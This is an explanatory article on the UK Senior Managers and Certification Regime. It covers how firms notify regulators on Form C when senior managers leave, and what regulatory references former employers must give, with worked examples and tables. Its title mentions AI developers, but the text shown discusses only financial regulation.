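# Departure notifications and regulatory references under the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and whether AI developers could use them

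## What is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and why does it follow people when they leave?

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) is a set of UK rules that makes named individuals in financial firms answerable for their conduct and for the areas of work they run. It started with banks in 2016 and now covers nearly every regulated financial firm. Most of its rules apply to people while they are in their jobs, but firms also have two duties concerning people who leave. A firm must notify the regulator when a senior manager leaves, and it must give a reference when another regulated firm wants to hire a former employee for certain jobs.

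Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. Those firms answer to both regulators and are called "dual-regulated". Most other firms, from fund managers to mortgage brokers, answer only to the FCA and are called "solo-regulated".

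The FCA explains that the regime is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, with the detail in the FCA's Handbook and, for dual-regulated firms, in PRA rules. The regulators can change their own rules after a consultation, as they did in April 2026, but changes to the Act have to wait for Parliament.

### Three layers of staff

Senior managers are the top tier and hold designated roles such as chief executive or head of compliance. A regulator must approve them, but the firm vets them first. According to the FCA's *Overview of the senior managers and certification regime*, as updated on 24 April 2026, the firm has to satisfy itself that a candidate is suitable before applying for approval. It should also run a criminal records check and ask past employers for references. After the appointment, the firm repeats its assessment every year.

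The regime makes one exception to prior approval because people can leave suddenly. Someone else can temporarily cover a vacant senior role without the regulator's consent. The firm used to have 12 weeks to get an application approved. Since 24 April 2026, under the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), it only has to submit the application within 12 weeks, and the stand-in can stay in the role until the regulator decides.

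Certified staff are employees below senior manager whose jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers, including many traders. The firm, rather than a regulator, approves them by issuing a certificate that expires after a year unless the firm renews it. Since April 2026, firms can issue the certificate by email and make the whole process part of their annual appraisals. About 139,000 people work in certified roles, according to FCA figures in EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The regulators proposed abolishing this layer of the regime in October 2026, but the existing rules still apply.

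Nearly everyone else has to follow only the Conduct Rules, which are basic standards such as acting with integrity, using due skill, care and diligence, and being open with the regulators. Senior managers and certified staff must follow them too, and senior managers have extra rules. The Conduct Rules don't apply to purely ancillary staff. When a firm disciplines someone for breaking a Conduct Rule, it has to report that to the regulator. The FCA's *Strengthening accountability in banking and insurance* (2016) sets out the Act's definition of disciplinary action, which is a formal written warning, a suspension or dismissal, or a reduction or recovery of pay.

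What the firm must do on the way out depends on the layer:

| Layer | Who vets the person | What happens when the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | The firm, then the FCA or PRA | The firm notifies the regulator; it must also give a reference if another regulated firm asks for one for a senior or certified job |
| Certified staff | The firm alone, every year | The firm updates a public FCA directory; the same reference duty applies |
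| Staff under the Conduct Rules only | Nobody, under this regime | No departure notice; the reference duty applies only if the next job is a senior or certified one |

The directory entry contains little information, but departures must be entered quickly. RegAlert (2026), a service that summarises regulatory documents, gives the deadline as 7 working days, compared with 20 for most other changes.

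### What the people in these roles answer for

Senior managers and certified staff have to be "fit and proper", a test that covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, firms assess certified staff on their qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics. A new employer can easily check some of these, such as whether someone passed an exam, but honesty is much harder to judge from outside.

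In 2016, the Banking Standards Board (BSB), a body that UK banks funded to raise standards in the industry, published *Fitness and Propriety definitions and sources of information*, which suggests what a firm might look at when assessing a candidate. For honesty and integrity, the suggestions include structured interviews, ethical or psychometric tests, and the regulatory reference. The working definition of reputation includes the views of previous employers. Interviews and tests show how a candidate performs over a few hours. The main reason for having the reference is that it is the only one of the three sources that comes from people who saw the candidate at work, possibly for years.

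Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities for each firm, setting out what they are in charge of there. The firm writes it for the approval application and revises it when the responsibilities change significantly. Since 24 April 2026, firms have had up to six months to send the regulator a revised version, and if there are several changes in that time, they need to send only the latest version. The regulator's copy can therefore be up to six months out of date.

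The regulator can use the statement to work out whom to pursue under the duty of responsibility, which is in section 66A(5) of the Act and applies to senior managers in every type of firm. When a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can personally penalise a senior manager who was responsible for that area at the time if the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. A manager who did take those steps is not liable under this provision.

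This kind of liability works only if the regulator knows who was responsible for each area on any given day, and someone who resigns remains liable for the period before they left. This is one reason the regime covers departures. Another concerns the next employer and goes back to the scandals that produced the regime.

### Where the regime came from

The regime's design comes largely from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013). Parliament had appointed the Commission in July 2012, with ten members from both Houses and the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie as chair. Taxpayers' cash outlay on rescuing banks after the 2008 crisis had peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. News then broke that traders had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks set through their own submissions and that was used in contracts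 worldwide.

Hardly any senior bankers had faced personal consequences, and the Commission wanted to know why. It put much of the blame on the Approved Persons Regime then in force, which it called "a complex and confused mess". The regime mostly consisted of vetting people before they took up certain posts, and nobody had to define what an approved person was responsible for. When something went wrong, senior bankers could plead ignorance or blame a committee, which left the regulator with no individual to hold to account. The regime also left out many of the people involved in the LIBOR scandal, so regulators could not take effective enforcement action against them.

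The Commission proposed to replace all this with a Senior Persons Regime for the people who really run banks, a Licensing Regime for other staff who could do serious harm, and a single set of Banking Standards Rules for both groups. It also wanted anyone giving up a senior responsibility to write a handover certificate for their successor. The present regime's three layers are recognisably these proposals under other names. The change from "licensing" to "certification" was deliberate. A minister told Parliament in December 2013 that a licence would suggest that a regulator had granted it, whereas the bank was meant to vouch for its own people (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

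The Commission wanted stricter enforcement than the law now provides. If a bank broke the rules, its senior people would have had to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps, or face action. Parliament enacted a version of this for banks, called the presumption of responsibility, but replaced it in 2016 with the present duty of responsibility, under which the regulator has to prove its case.

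The Commission observed that a restriction on practising is no use if a banker can escape it by changing employer, and it recommended that banks report disciplinary action to the regulators. It was surprisingly tentative about whether a banker's next employer should be told of a disciplinary dismissal. It asked only that regulators "explore" the idea, and it acknowledged that there might be legal difficulties.

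The push for something firmer came two years later, when the Bank of England's *Fair and Effective Markets Review Final Report* of June 2015 examined the markets in bonds, currencies and commodities. It discusses at some length "rolling bad apples", people with poor conduct records who move from firm to firm without the new employer finding out. Firms told the reviewers that references had become less and less informative. Employers feared that former employees would sue over unflattering references. Many departures ended in a settlement agreement that limited what the firm would disclose. Some people resigned before an investigation had finished, so there was no finding to pass on.

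This evidence is mostly testimony from firms, which have their own reasons to complain about the law on references. Their account is still plausible, because the firm losing the employee gains nothing from candour and risks a lawsuit, while the harm from its silence falls on the firm that is hiring.

The new regime risked making the problem worse. Under the old one, the regulator had approved many people itself, drawing on what it had learned from supervising firms and from their reports. Certification handed that judgement to employers, who did not have this information. Many respondents warned that the loss of information would be serious. The reviewers were not convinced that the old system had ever kept unsuitable people out of these markets, and they rejected keeping a central licensing database because the reform was meant to make firms responsible for their own staff. Instead, they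 recommended that the regulators consult on a compulsory form for references, since firms would have to share what they knew if they were to do the vetting.

The FCA and PRA consulted on rules in October 2015 and received 30 responses, most of them supportive of the main principles. The FCA tied its final rules, published in September 2016, to the fit and proper test. The Act requires a firm to be satisfied that a person is fit and proper, and the FCA regards references as a key tool for judging this.

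### How it spread, and the two duties on departure

Parliament passed the underlying legislation in December 2013, and the regime took effect on 7 March 2016 for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms. On 7 March 2017, the full reference rules replaced interim rules for banks and insurers. The full certification requirements took effect the same day, and the Conduct Rules were extended to ordinary bank staff. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, insurers came fully into the regime in December 2018, solo-regulated firms in December 2019, and the administrators of financial benchmarks, whom the FCA had left out of the 2019 extension, in December 2020. Today every solo-regulated firm, whatever its size, has to give a reference when another regulated firm properly asks for one.

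The government now thinks parts of the Act are too rigid. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026), it commits to removing certification from the statute and letting the regulators decide what should replace it. The regulators' rules would then govern checks on the suitability of staff below senior manager level.

The departure notice and the regulatory reference may describe the same exit, but they are separate duties with different recipients. If a bank's head of compliance resigns, the bank has to notify the regulator on Form C, whether or not the person has another job to go to. No other employer receives that notice. If the same person applies a year later to run compliance at an insurer, the insurer has to ask the bank for a regulatory reference, and the bank has to answer. The bank sends the insurer this information only because the insurer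 is hiring.

The two duties also cover different people. Form C is for senior managers, so a certified trader who leaves under suspicion of misconduct may later get a damaging reference but won't have a Form C. When a senior manager retires or takes a job outside financial regulation, the regulator receives a Form C, but there may never be a regulatory reference.

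## What must a firm tell the regulator when a senior manager leaves?

A firm must notify the regulator on Form C within ten business days after a senior manager permanently leaves a role. If the exit may reflect badly on the person, the firm must also warn the regulator that the form is coming, within one business day where possible. The FCA sets this out in chapter SUP 10C.14 of its Handbook's Supervision manual, which it last updated on 24 April 2026. Older texts give the Form C deadline as seven business days, but it is ten under the rule's present wording, which dates from 2 June 2021.

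The Handbook marks binding rules R and guidance G. The ten-day deadline is a rule, but the one-day target for the warning is guidance on a rule that requires it "as soon as practicable", so a firm that takes two days for a good reason hasn't necessarily broken the rule.

Banks, insurers and other dual-regulated firms must also follow the PRA's rules for the roles the PRA designates. The June 2021 version of those rules had the same ten-day deadline and the same kind of early warning. Both regulators use the same Form C.

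### When a departure counts as permanent

The ten days start when the person "permanently ceases" to perform the role, which the FCA takes to mean that they no longer have approval to perform it. They can return to the role later, but the firm would have to apply for approval again. The FCA's examples are resignation, dismissal, retirement, death, a move to another firm and a move within the same firm. The duty therefore applies when a bank's finance director becomes its chief executive.

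When a senior manager moves to another role in the same firm or group, and leaving the old role makes a new application necessary, the firm generally uses Form E instead of Form C. Form E combines the notice about the old role with the application for approval in the new one. If the person joins an unrelated company, the old firm sends Form C and the new firm submits a new application, because approval covers only one role at one firm.

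Sick leave and parental leave don't count as permanent if the firm keeps the job open. The manager's approval continues, so they don't need fresh approval when they return. If the absence lasts more than 12 weeks, though, the firm must notify the FCA on Form D and send another Form D when the manager comes back. During the absence, the firm must still report anything it learns about the manager's fitness and carry out its yearly assessment, without the manager's participation if asking for it would be inappropriate.

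| When the firm uses the form | Form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A senior manager permanently leaves a role | C | Ten business days after the person stops |
| A senior manager leaves one role and so needs approval for another in the same firm or group | E | Ten business days after the person stops the old role |
| A senior manager has been away for more than 12 weeks | D | Seven business days after the 12 weeks end |
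| A senior manager returns from such an absence | D | Seven business days after the return |
| The firm learns something material to a senior manager's fitness, and neither Form C nor its early warning applies | D | As soon as practicable, and at most seven business days |

A firm can send Form C or Form E before the leaving date, and must correct the date if it turns out to be wrong. When a senior manager works for a firm through a contractor, the regulated firm, not the contractor, must notify the FCA.

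### What the firm writes on Form C, and who sees it

The PRA's *Form C* (2023) is the full draft of the form that the regulators circulated in October 2023. The FCA's *SUP 10C Annex 5R Form C* dates the current version 21 December 2023, so some of the wording may have changed since.

The firm begins with the person's identity, including their date of birth, National Insurance number and private address. It then lists every senior role the person is giving up, with the date for each, and ticks a reason. There are eight reasons, in two columns:

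- **Column A:** internal move, resignation, redundancy, retirement, end of contract.
- **Column B:** dismissal or termination, suspension, other.

If the firm ticks anything in column B, it must give a full explanation in a free-text section and, according to an instruction above the boxes, contact the regulator by telephone, fax or email before sending the form.

When a person resigns while under investigation, the firm ticks a box in column A, where there is no such prompt. The draft also has no box for an investigation. The Handbook requires the firm to warn the FCA about this kind of exit, just as it does for a dismissal, but personnel staff who worked only from the boxes could easily miss this.

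The firm next states whether it is also using the form to report disciplinary action or grounds for withdrawing the person's approval. If so, it ticks the Conduct Rules it believes the person broke, gives details of each breach, and describes the action it took and why. The form ends with an open question about any other information that "the approved person or the firm considers to be relevant". The regulators tell firms to include information if they are unsure whether it is relevant, and not to leave information out because it is already public.

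Only the firm signs the form. Its signatory confirms that the contents are accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The form has no space for the leaver to sign or to confirm having read it.

The regulators seem to expect the leaver to be involved. They invite information from both the leaver and the firm in the form's open question, and the cover page refers to notes that will help both of them answer the questions. But SUP 10C.14 doesn't require the firm to show the leaver a draft, ask for comments or send a copy. A firm can therefore file its account of a bitter exit without the leaver seeing it. The leaver's remaining route is data protection law. The form refers to the regulators' privacy notices, which explain whom to contact about exercising rights over personal information, but someone who doesn't know what the firm wrote may not think to do this.

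### When a Form C is "qualified"

A Form C that contains adverse information is "qualified". The word has nothing to do with qualifications, and means roughly that the notice comes with a reservation about the person. Under the FCA rule, a Form C is qualified if any of the following is true:

1. The information relates to the firm having dismissed or suspended the senior manager.
2. It relates to the senior manager resigning while under investigation by the firm, the FCA or any other regulatory body.
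3. It otherwise reasonably suggests that it may affect the FCA's assessment of whether the person is fit and proper.
4. It includes a notice under section 63(2A) or section 64C of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which cover grounds for withdrawing approval and disciplinary action.

Dismissal, suspension and resignation under investigation are fairly easy to establish. The firm doesn't need to have concluded that there was misconduct, and its own investigation counts as much as one by the FCA. This makes it hard for someone to leave quietly before an investigation ends, but it also means that someone who resigns while the firm is investigating them on flimsy grounds gets a qualified Form C.

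Deciding whether information "may affect" the FCA's assessment takes more judgement, and the threshold is low. This test covers cases that the other triggers miss. For example, a manager who resigns the day before the firm opens an investigation has not resigned while under investigation, but the firm presumably already had the information that prompted it.

A firm must warn the FCA once it knows that its Form C will be qualified, or has information that reasonably points that way. This can be well before the person leaves. The firm can warn by telephone, email or fax. If it telephones, it should speak to its usual supervisory contact, and the FCA says a voicemail or a message left with somebody else is unlikely to be good enough. If no Form C follows, perhaps because a suspended manager has gone back to work, the firm should explain why in due course.

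### The statutory duties behind the form

A firm has two duties under the Act throughout a senior manager's time in the role, and it uses Form C to fulfil them if the manager is leaving.

Under section 63 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can withdraw a person's approval if it considers that the person is not fit and proper. Subsection (2A) requires a firm to consider at least once a year whether there are grounds for a regulator to do this to any senior manager whose approval the firm applied for. The firm must notify the regulator of any grounds it believes exist. This duty depends on the firm's own opinion, so a suspicion it is still undecided about doesn't trigger it. Such a suspicion may still trigger the duty to report information material to the person's fitness, which applies whether or not the firm has reached a view.

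Section 64C of the Act requires a firm to report disciplinary action only if the reason for the action is one that the regulator has specified in rules. The reason the FCA has specified is a breach of the Conduct Rules. Dismissing a senior manager for dishonesty therefore requires a section 64C notice, while dismissing one for missing sales targets normally doesn't. Any dismissal, whatever the reason, leads to a qualified Form C.

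Parliament may amend or repeal section 64C. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Bill would remove the notification requirements for the Conduct Rules, according to *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

A firm that lies on Form C risks prosecution, although the offence is narrower than the Handbook suggests. The FCA warns firms that "failing to disclose relevant information" may be a criminal offence under section 398 of the Act. Section 398, in *Part XXVII Offences*, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give a regulator information that is false or misleading in a material particular, while purporting to comply with a requirement. The penalty is a fine.

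On that wording, a firm that sends nothing seems to fall outside the offence because it has given no information, though it has broken the FCA's rules and could face disciplinary action. A firm that ticks "resignation" and deliberately leaves out the investigation is more likely to commit the offence, because the omission could make the form as a whole misleading even though what the firm wrote is true.

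Departing executives often negotiate over what their employer will say about them, but the firm's duties to inform the regulator under SUP 10C.14 apply whatever the two have agreed. The FCA gives the example of a COT3, a settlement reached through Acas, the public conciliation service for employment disputes. The FCA also says that firms shouldn't make agreements that could conflict with these duties. A similar restriction applies to agreements that limit references.

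### A worked example

Suppose the head of compliance at a solo-regulated investment firm resigns with immediate effect on Monday 1 June 2026. The firm hasn't finished investigating whether she ignored warnings about one of its trading desks.

The firm knows on the day she resigns that it will have to send a qualified Form C. It should warn the FCA by Tuesday 2 June if possible. Form C is due by Monday 15 June, the tenth business day after she stopped. The firm ticks "resignation" and describes the investigation in the free-text section. It can't delay the form past the deadline to wait for the investigation to finish.

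The FCA may already know about the matter when it receives the warning. If the firm's earlier findings were material to her fitness, the firm should have reported them on Form D within seven business days of making them, while she was still in the job.

If she had given six months' notice and kept working, the firm would still have needed to warn the FCA at once, because it would have known that it would have to submit a qualified Form C. The form itself wouldn't have been due until ten business days after she stopped working.

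Now change one fact. There is no investigation, and she resigns on the same day because she disagrees with the board about how fast the firm should expand into a risky market. The firm still owes the FCA a Form C by 15 June, but the grounds for qualifying it fall away:

| Trigger | She resigns under investigation | She resigns over policy, with no investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal or suspension | No, unless the firm had suspended her first | No |
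| Resignation while under investigation | Yes | No |
| Other information that may affect the FCA's view of her fitness | Probably, depending on what the firm has found | No, unless the firm holds something else against her |
| Notice under section 63(2A) or 64C | Only if the firm had disciplined her for breaking a Conduct Rule, or had concluded that there were grounds for withdrawing her approval | No |

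One trigger is enough, so the firm in the original version must warn the FCA even though most of the other answers are uncertain. In the altered version, the firm has no duty under these rules to telephone anyone. It only has to tick "resignation", as before.

In the altered version, the entry about her fitness needs the most attention. An honest disagreement about strategy gives no reason to doubt anybody's integrity or competence. But such disputes seldom stay confined to strategy, and the firm may believe that she copied confidential files as she left or misled the board during the argument. It would then have to consider whether to qualify the form, and it would be judging someone it had just fallen out with.

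Form C has no question about why a person resigned. If a compliance chief resigns because the board ignored her and the firm adds nothing, the FCA learns only her name, her role, the date and the fact that she resigned, just as it would if she had left for a better salary. The firm could volunteer the reason in answer to the form's open question, and she has a separate duty to disclose certain matters to the regulators. The qualified Form C identifies exits that may reflect badly on the individual, but there is no equivalent for exits that may reflect badly on the firm.

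### What happens to her approval

A senior manager's approval ends automatically when she stops doing the job, without any decision by the FCA. To withdraw the approval of a serving senior manager, the FCA would have to send her a warning notice and then a decision notice under section 63, and she could take the case to a tribunal. A manager whose approval lapses on departure gets none of these protections, even if the Form C contains serious allegations, because no regulator has made a finding against her. The allegations stay in the regulator's files and could matter if another firm later applies for her approval.

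Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that the FCA's October 2026 proposals would replace prior approval for some roles with a notice from the firm that it has appointed someone. It also reports lawyers' warnings that unsuitable people could get through. SUP 10C.14 currently applies Form C to people whom the FCA has approved, so the FCA would presumably have to rewrite the departure rules for roles that no longer need approval.

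### Filling the post: the 12-week rule

Under the 12-week rule, somebody else can do a senior manager's job temporarily without the FCA's approval. The FCA's *SUP 10C.3A The 12-week rule*, in force since 24 April 2026, limits this to absences that are temporary or "reasonably unforeseen". An immediate resignation qualifies, but a retirement agreed a year earlier doesn't. Nor does the end of a fixed-term contract, which the firm could foresee from the first day. The firm also can't use the rule if a manager gives long notice of resignation and then falls ill just before the notice expires, because the firm already knew it would need a replacement.

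In the example, a stand-in who starts on 1 June can serve for just under 12 weeks, until 23 August. If the firm submits a valid and complete application for a successor before then, the stand-in can stay until the FCA decides or, if the FCA turns the candidate down, until any tribunal case ends.

The wait is usually much shorter. In its latest quarterly figures in April 2026, the FCA reported deciding 94.7% of senior manager applications within two months and 99.7% within three. Even so, a firm that applied at the last moment in August could have an unapproved head of compliance into November.

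A minority of respondents to the consultation asked for six months to apply. The FCA refused because it didn't want people in senior roles for long periods without approval. A firm that needs longer to find a permanent successor can apply for approval of an interim one, and the stand-in can fill the role while the FCA considers the interim candidate.

Several conditions partly make up for the lost vetting. The firm must make sure the stand-in is fit and proper, though it can take into account how short the job will be. The stand-in must follow the additional Conduct Rules for senior managers, and the firm must report any breach of those rules as soon as practicable rather than in an annual return. The FCA requires every firm of that type to allocate some of the departed manager's responsibilities to a senior manager. The firm should move these to another approved senior manager, and can't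 give them to the stand-in unless the stand-in is already one.

Firms don't routinely have to tell the FCA that they are using the 12-week rule, unless it could fairly expect to hear about the appointment, for example because it might doubt the stand-in's suitability. Otherwise, the FCA may learn from Form C that the head of compliance has left, but not who is now doing her job. It is odd that the FCA gets a one-day warning about a departure but no regular notice about the unapproved stand-in.

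### Handing over the work

Larger firms must also make sure the successor knows what they are taking on. According to the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, these handover rules apply to banks, most of the larger insurers and "enhanced scope" firms, which are mainly solo-regulated firms above certain size thresholds. On 10 July 2026 the FCA raised some of these thresholds by 30%, so fewer firms are likely to be enhanced scope now.

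Under the FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, the firm must take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager, by the day they start, the information they could reasonably expect to need. The same information has to go to anyone who supervises the new manager. It should include details of possible or unresolved breaches of regulatory requirements and of any unresolved concerns from regulators. It should also include judgement and opinion, and an assessment of which problems to deal with first.

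The firm should take reasonable steps to get the departing manager to contribute to the handover, including by giving their opinions. One way is the handover certificate that the Parliamentary Commission had proposed. The FCA made it optional and accepts that asking for one will sometimes be impractical.

The manager in the example may refuse to write a handover note if she walked out in the middle of an investigation or after a row with the board, and the firm may not want to read one. If she does write down her objections to the expansion plan, they go to her successor and the people who supervise that successor. The firm must keep records of how it met the handover duty, but these rules do not require it to send the handover material to the FCA.

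### What the public can see

Very little of this becomes public. Section 347 of the Act requires the FCA to keep a record of authorised firms, approved persons and certain others, and to let anyone inspect it. Once the head of compliance has left, the record should no longer show her as approved for that role at that firm.

When a certified staff member leaves, the firm reports the departure to the Directory, the part of the public record that covers certified staff and some other people. It doesn't file a Form C, because certified staff don't need the regulator's approval. Under the FCA's *SUP 16.26 Reporting of information about Directory persons*, the firm must update the Directory within seven business days of the person ceasing to perform the certified function, whatever the reason. The same deadline applies to company directors who don't hold a senior management role under the regime,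 and to certain sole traders and representatives.

The FCA relaxed the deadline for most other Directory changes in April 2026 but kept the one for departures. Most of the firms and trade bodies it had consulted agreed with keeping it, because of the higher risk of fraud and harm to consumers. Someone who has left a firm but still appears in the Directory as working there could use the entry to win a customer's trust. The FCA doesn't verify what firms enter, so a customer who checks the Directory relies on the former employer to have updated it.

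Firms also give the FCA each person's date of birth and National Insurance or passport number, to prevent confusion between people with similar names. The FCA doesn't publish these details. A firm can leave out a person's workplace if it believes publishing it would put them at risk.

Form C stays with the regulators. SUP 10C.14 contains no provision for publishing it, and the Act restricts what regulators can do with confidential information. The PRA's *SUP Supervision manual*, in guidance from 2013, said that the PRA must keep information it gathers in supervision confidential unless it has lawful authority to disclose it, such as an exception in the regulations or the necessary consent. A firm thinking of hiring the former head of compliance can look her up and see that she no longer holds her old role, but it can't see whether her Form C was qualified and has to ask her former employer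 for a reference.

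## What must a former employer tell the next one?

When one regulated firm asks another for a regulatory reference, the former employer must disclose the roles the person held, any finding that they weren't fit and proper, and any disciplinary action it took against them for breaking the Conduct Rules. It must also disclose anything else it reasonably considers relevant to their fitness. It usually has to go back only six years.

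The FCA sets out these duties in *SYSC 22 Regulatory references*, a chapter of its Handbook last updated on 24 April 2026. Dual-regulated firms must also follow the PRA's rules on references, and can meet both sets of requirements in one document.

### Which jobs need a reference, and by when

The hiring firm must take reasonable steps to get references by the deadlines below. If it doesn't get them in time, it must keep trying.

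| Appointment | Deadline for getting the reference |
|---|---|
| Senior manager, or another role that needs a regulator's approval | One month before the regulator's time for deciding the application runs out |
| Certified role | Before the firm issues the certificate |
| Board director who doesn't need approval, at a UK firm in the regime's core or enhanced category | Before the appointment |
| Certain non-executive directors and holders of key functions at dual-regulated firms | None in the FCA's rules, which don't oblige the hiring firm to ask but do oblige a former employer to answer |

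The category of board directors became broader in April 2026. Before then, it covered only directors whose fitness the firm already had to assess under certain other requirements.

A regulator currently has three months to decide an application to approve a senior manager, so the deadline in theory lets the hiring firm wait two months after applying to get the reference. But the FCA normally expects the firm to have it before applying. The FCA accepts a delay mainly where asking early could breach the confidentiality of a corporate deal, trigger a premature public announcement, or deter a candidate who doesn't want their current employer to know they are leaving. If the FCA wants to know what is in the reference before it decides, it can ask for the information and extend its own deadline until the information arrives.

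If a certified role falls vacant and the firm couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, the FCA lets the firm issue the certificate first and get the reference as soon as it reasonably can. The firm should reconsider the certificate if the reference raises concerns. Renewing a certificate each year also counts as issuing one, but the firm can normally rely on the reference it already has unless the person's job has changed in a major way.

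Certificates are probably the most common reason for a reference because so many people work in certified roles. If the regulators abolish certification, as they proposed in October 2026, they will have to decide which jobs below senior manager level still need a reference. EconoTimes reports that the consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to issue final requirements in the first half of that year and proposes to bring them into force in the second half, depending on the Bill's progress through Parliament.

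### Whom the hiring firm asks, and who must answer

The hiring firm has to ask for a reference from the candidate's current employer and everyone who has employed them in the past six years. It may need the candidate's help to list them, because the Handbook defines "employer" more broadly than usual. For example, the definition may cover a bank that took someone on secondment from another company. If a former employer belongs to the same group as the hiring firm and the two have adequate arrangements for sharing the relevant records, the hiring firm doesn't need to ask that employer for a reference.

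A former employer must answer if all of the following are true:

- it is a regulated firm;
- it employs the person now, or did so at some time in the six years before the request;
- the request concerns one of the jobs in the table above;
- the hiring firm has told it what the reference is for.

The hiring firm can meet the last condition by attaching the FCA's template. It doesn't have to list the information it wants, because the rules already set out what a regulated former employer must provide. The former employer must also answer if the hiring firm uses an unregulated company to collect references, as long as the former employer knows whom that company is acting for.

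The firm's duty to disclose is the same whether the person resigned, was made redundant, was dismissed or reached the end of a fixed term. A firm must not make any agreement, on departure or at any other time, that limits its ability to disclose information under these rules, and if it does, it must still disclose. The FCA introduced this ban to deal with the settlement agreements that firms complained about in 2015.

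The April 2026 amendments extended the duty to requests from businesses that are still applying for authorisation, if they would come under the regime once authorised. A start-up bank can therefore check its future senior managers before it opens.

An appointed representative, which does regulated business under the responsibility of an authorised firm, has a lighter duty. It should disclose relevant information about fitness but doesn't have to use the template, answer its questions about discipline or update the reference later. The authorised firm is responsible for making sure the representative replies.

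### The template, question by question

Regulated firms must use the form in the FCA's *SYSC 22 Annex 1 Template for regulatory references given by SMCR firms*. They can make minor changes to the format but can't leave out any of its seven questions. A firm with nothing to disclose under a yes-or-no question must tick "No". An employer that fears a lawsuit therefore can't keep quiet about a disciplinary dismissal without giving a false answer.

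Question A is whether the person held a certified role or a role that needed a regulator's approval. Question B is whether they held certain other positions, such as a board seat that didn't need approval.

If either answer is yes, the firm names each position and gives its dates under **question C**. For an approved role, it must also say whether the approval was subject to any condition, suspension, restriction or time limit. This could alert the hiring firm to a problem, since a regulator may have limited what the person could do.

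Under **question D**, the firm states whether the person had any other role there and gives brief details, such as the job title and department. In 2015 the regulators also proposed a summary of the person's responsibilities, but the FCA dropped this in 2016 after some firms called it disproportionate.

**Question E** is whether the firm concluded that the person was not fit and proper. If it did but took no disciplinary action as a result, it must set out the facts behind the conclusion. The question covers only conclusions reached in a formal assessment. For senior managers, this means the continuing assessment of their fitness, including the yearly review, and for certified staff, it means the decision to issue or renew a certificate. If a trader's manager privately decides in March that the trader is dishonest, and the trader leaves in May before the certificate comes up for renewal,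 the firm may have no conclusion to report.

**Question F** covers disciplinary action for breaking a Conduct Rule or for not being fit and proper. The firm describes the breaches, says when they happened, and explains the basis for the action and its outcome. "Disciplinary action" has the same statutory meaning here as in reports to the regulators.

The FCA explained in 2016 that suspending someone during an investigation doesn't count as disciplinary action for this purpose. Cutting a bonus counts if the firm did it because of a breach, but not if it did so because profits fell.

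A firm can't avoid question F by disciplining someone under its own staff handbook and never mentioning the Conduct Rules. When asked for a reference, it should consider whether the conduct it punished amounted to a breach, if it hasn't already. Suppose a firm gave an employee a written warning for "inaccurate expenses claims". If the employee had invented the expenses, the firm would probably have to conclude that they had broken the rule on acting with integrity, and report the warning. There is an exception for some older cases where the firm's records don't show whether there was a breach.

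The regulators originally wanted firms to disclose every breach of the Conduct Rules, even those that hadn't led to discipline. They narrowed this after the Treasury removed banks' statutory duty to report all known or suspected breaches to the regulators. The answer to question F therefore depends heavily on how readily the former employer disciplines people. If two traders at different firms did the same thing, and one firm issued a written warning while the other settled the matter with a conversation, only the first firm has anything to report under this question.

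Question G partly fills this gap. The firm must state whether it knows of any other information that it reasonably considers relevant to the person's fitness. The FCA clarified in April 2026 that a firm shouldn't report a breach of the Conduct Rules under question F if the breach didn't lead to disciplinary action. The firm should include the breach under question G if it would be reasonable to consider it relevant, and can otherwise leave it out.

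A firm answering question G must take into account a short list of factors:

- the Handbook's main criteria for judging whether someone is fit and proper;
- complaints against the person from eligible customers, if they are relevant and either still open or upheld;
- money the person still owes from commission payments;
- for some firms, how long customers keep the life insurance policies the person sold.

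Most of these concern salespeople. A firm writing a reference for a head of compliance or a chief risk officer has little to go on except the general criteria. In 2016, firms warned that they would reach different views about what was relevant. The FCA decided against further guidance on what "all relevant information" means and left firms to judge each case.

The former employer doesn't have to disclose information it hasn't properly verified, which matters most when someone leaves during an investigation. It also doesn't have to pass on the results of a criminal records check, since the hiring firm should run its own if it needs one. Some respondents to the FCA's review thought the template might not lead firms to disclose adverse information.

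The table below applies questions E, F and G to some typical cases, all from the past six years.

| What happened | Where it goes in the reference |
|---|---|
| The firm gave a formal written warning for breaking a Conduct Rule | Question F |
| The firm found a breach of a Conduct Rule but took no disciplinary action | Question G if relevant to fitness, otherwise nowhere |
| The firm refused to renew a certificate because the person wasn't fit and proper, and took no disciplinary action | Question E, with the facts |
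| The firm suspended someone during an investigation and then cleared them | Not question F |
| The firm cut everyone's bonuses after a bad year | Nowhere |
| Customers made several complaints about the person, which the firm upheld | Question G if relevant to fitness |

None of the seven questions is about why the person left or whether the firm sent the regulator a qualified Form C. There is no box for a resignation, but a firm may decide that the circumstances of an exit belong under question G.

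The template is a minimum, and a firm can add other material if it takes reasonable care that the material is accurate and fair. If it reports a breach but considers it very uncharacteristic of the person, whose record has been exemplary since, it should say so. If new facts have led it to revise an earlier conclusion, it can qualify the conclusion or leave it out.

### The six-year window

The answers to questions A to F, and normally to question G, cover the period from six years before the request to the date of the reference. This includes the time between the request and the firm's reply.

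If several events form a single course of conduct, such as long-running market manipulation, the six-year period doesn't start until the conduct has ended. The firm may then have to disclose individual acts that are more than six years old.

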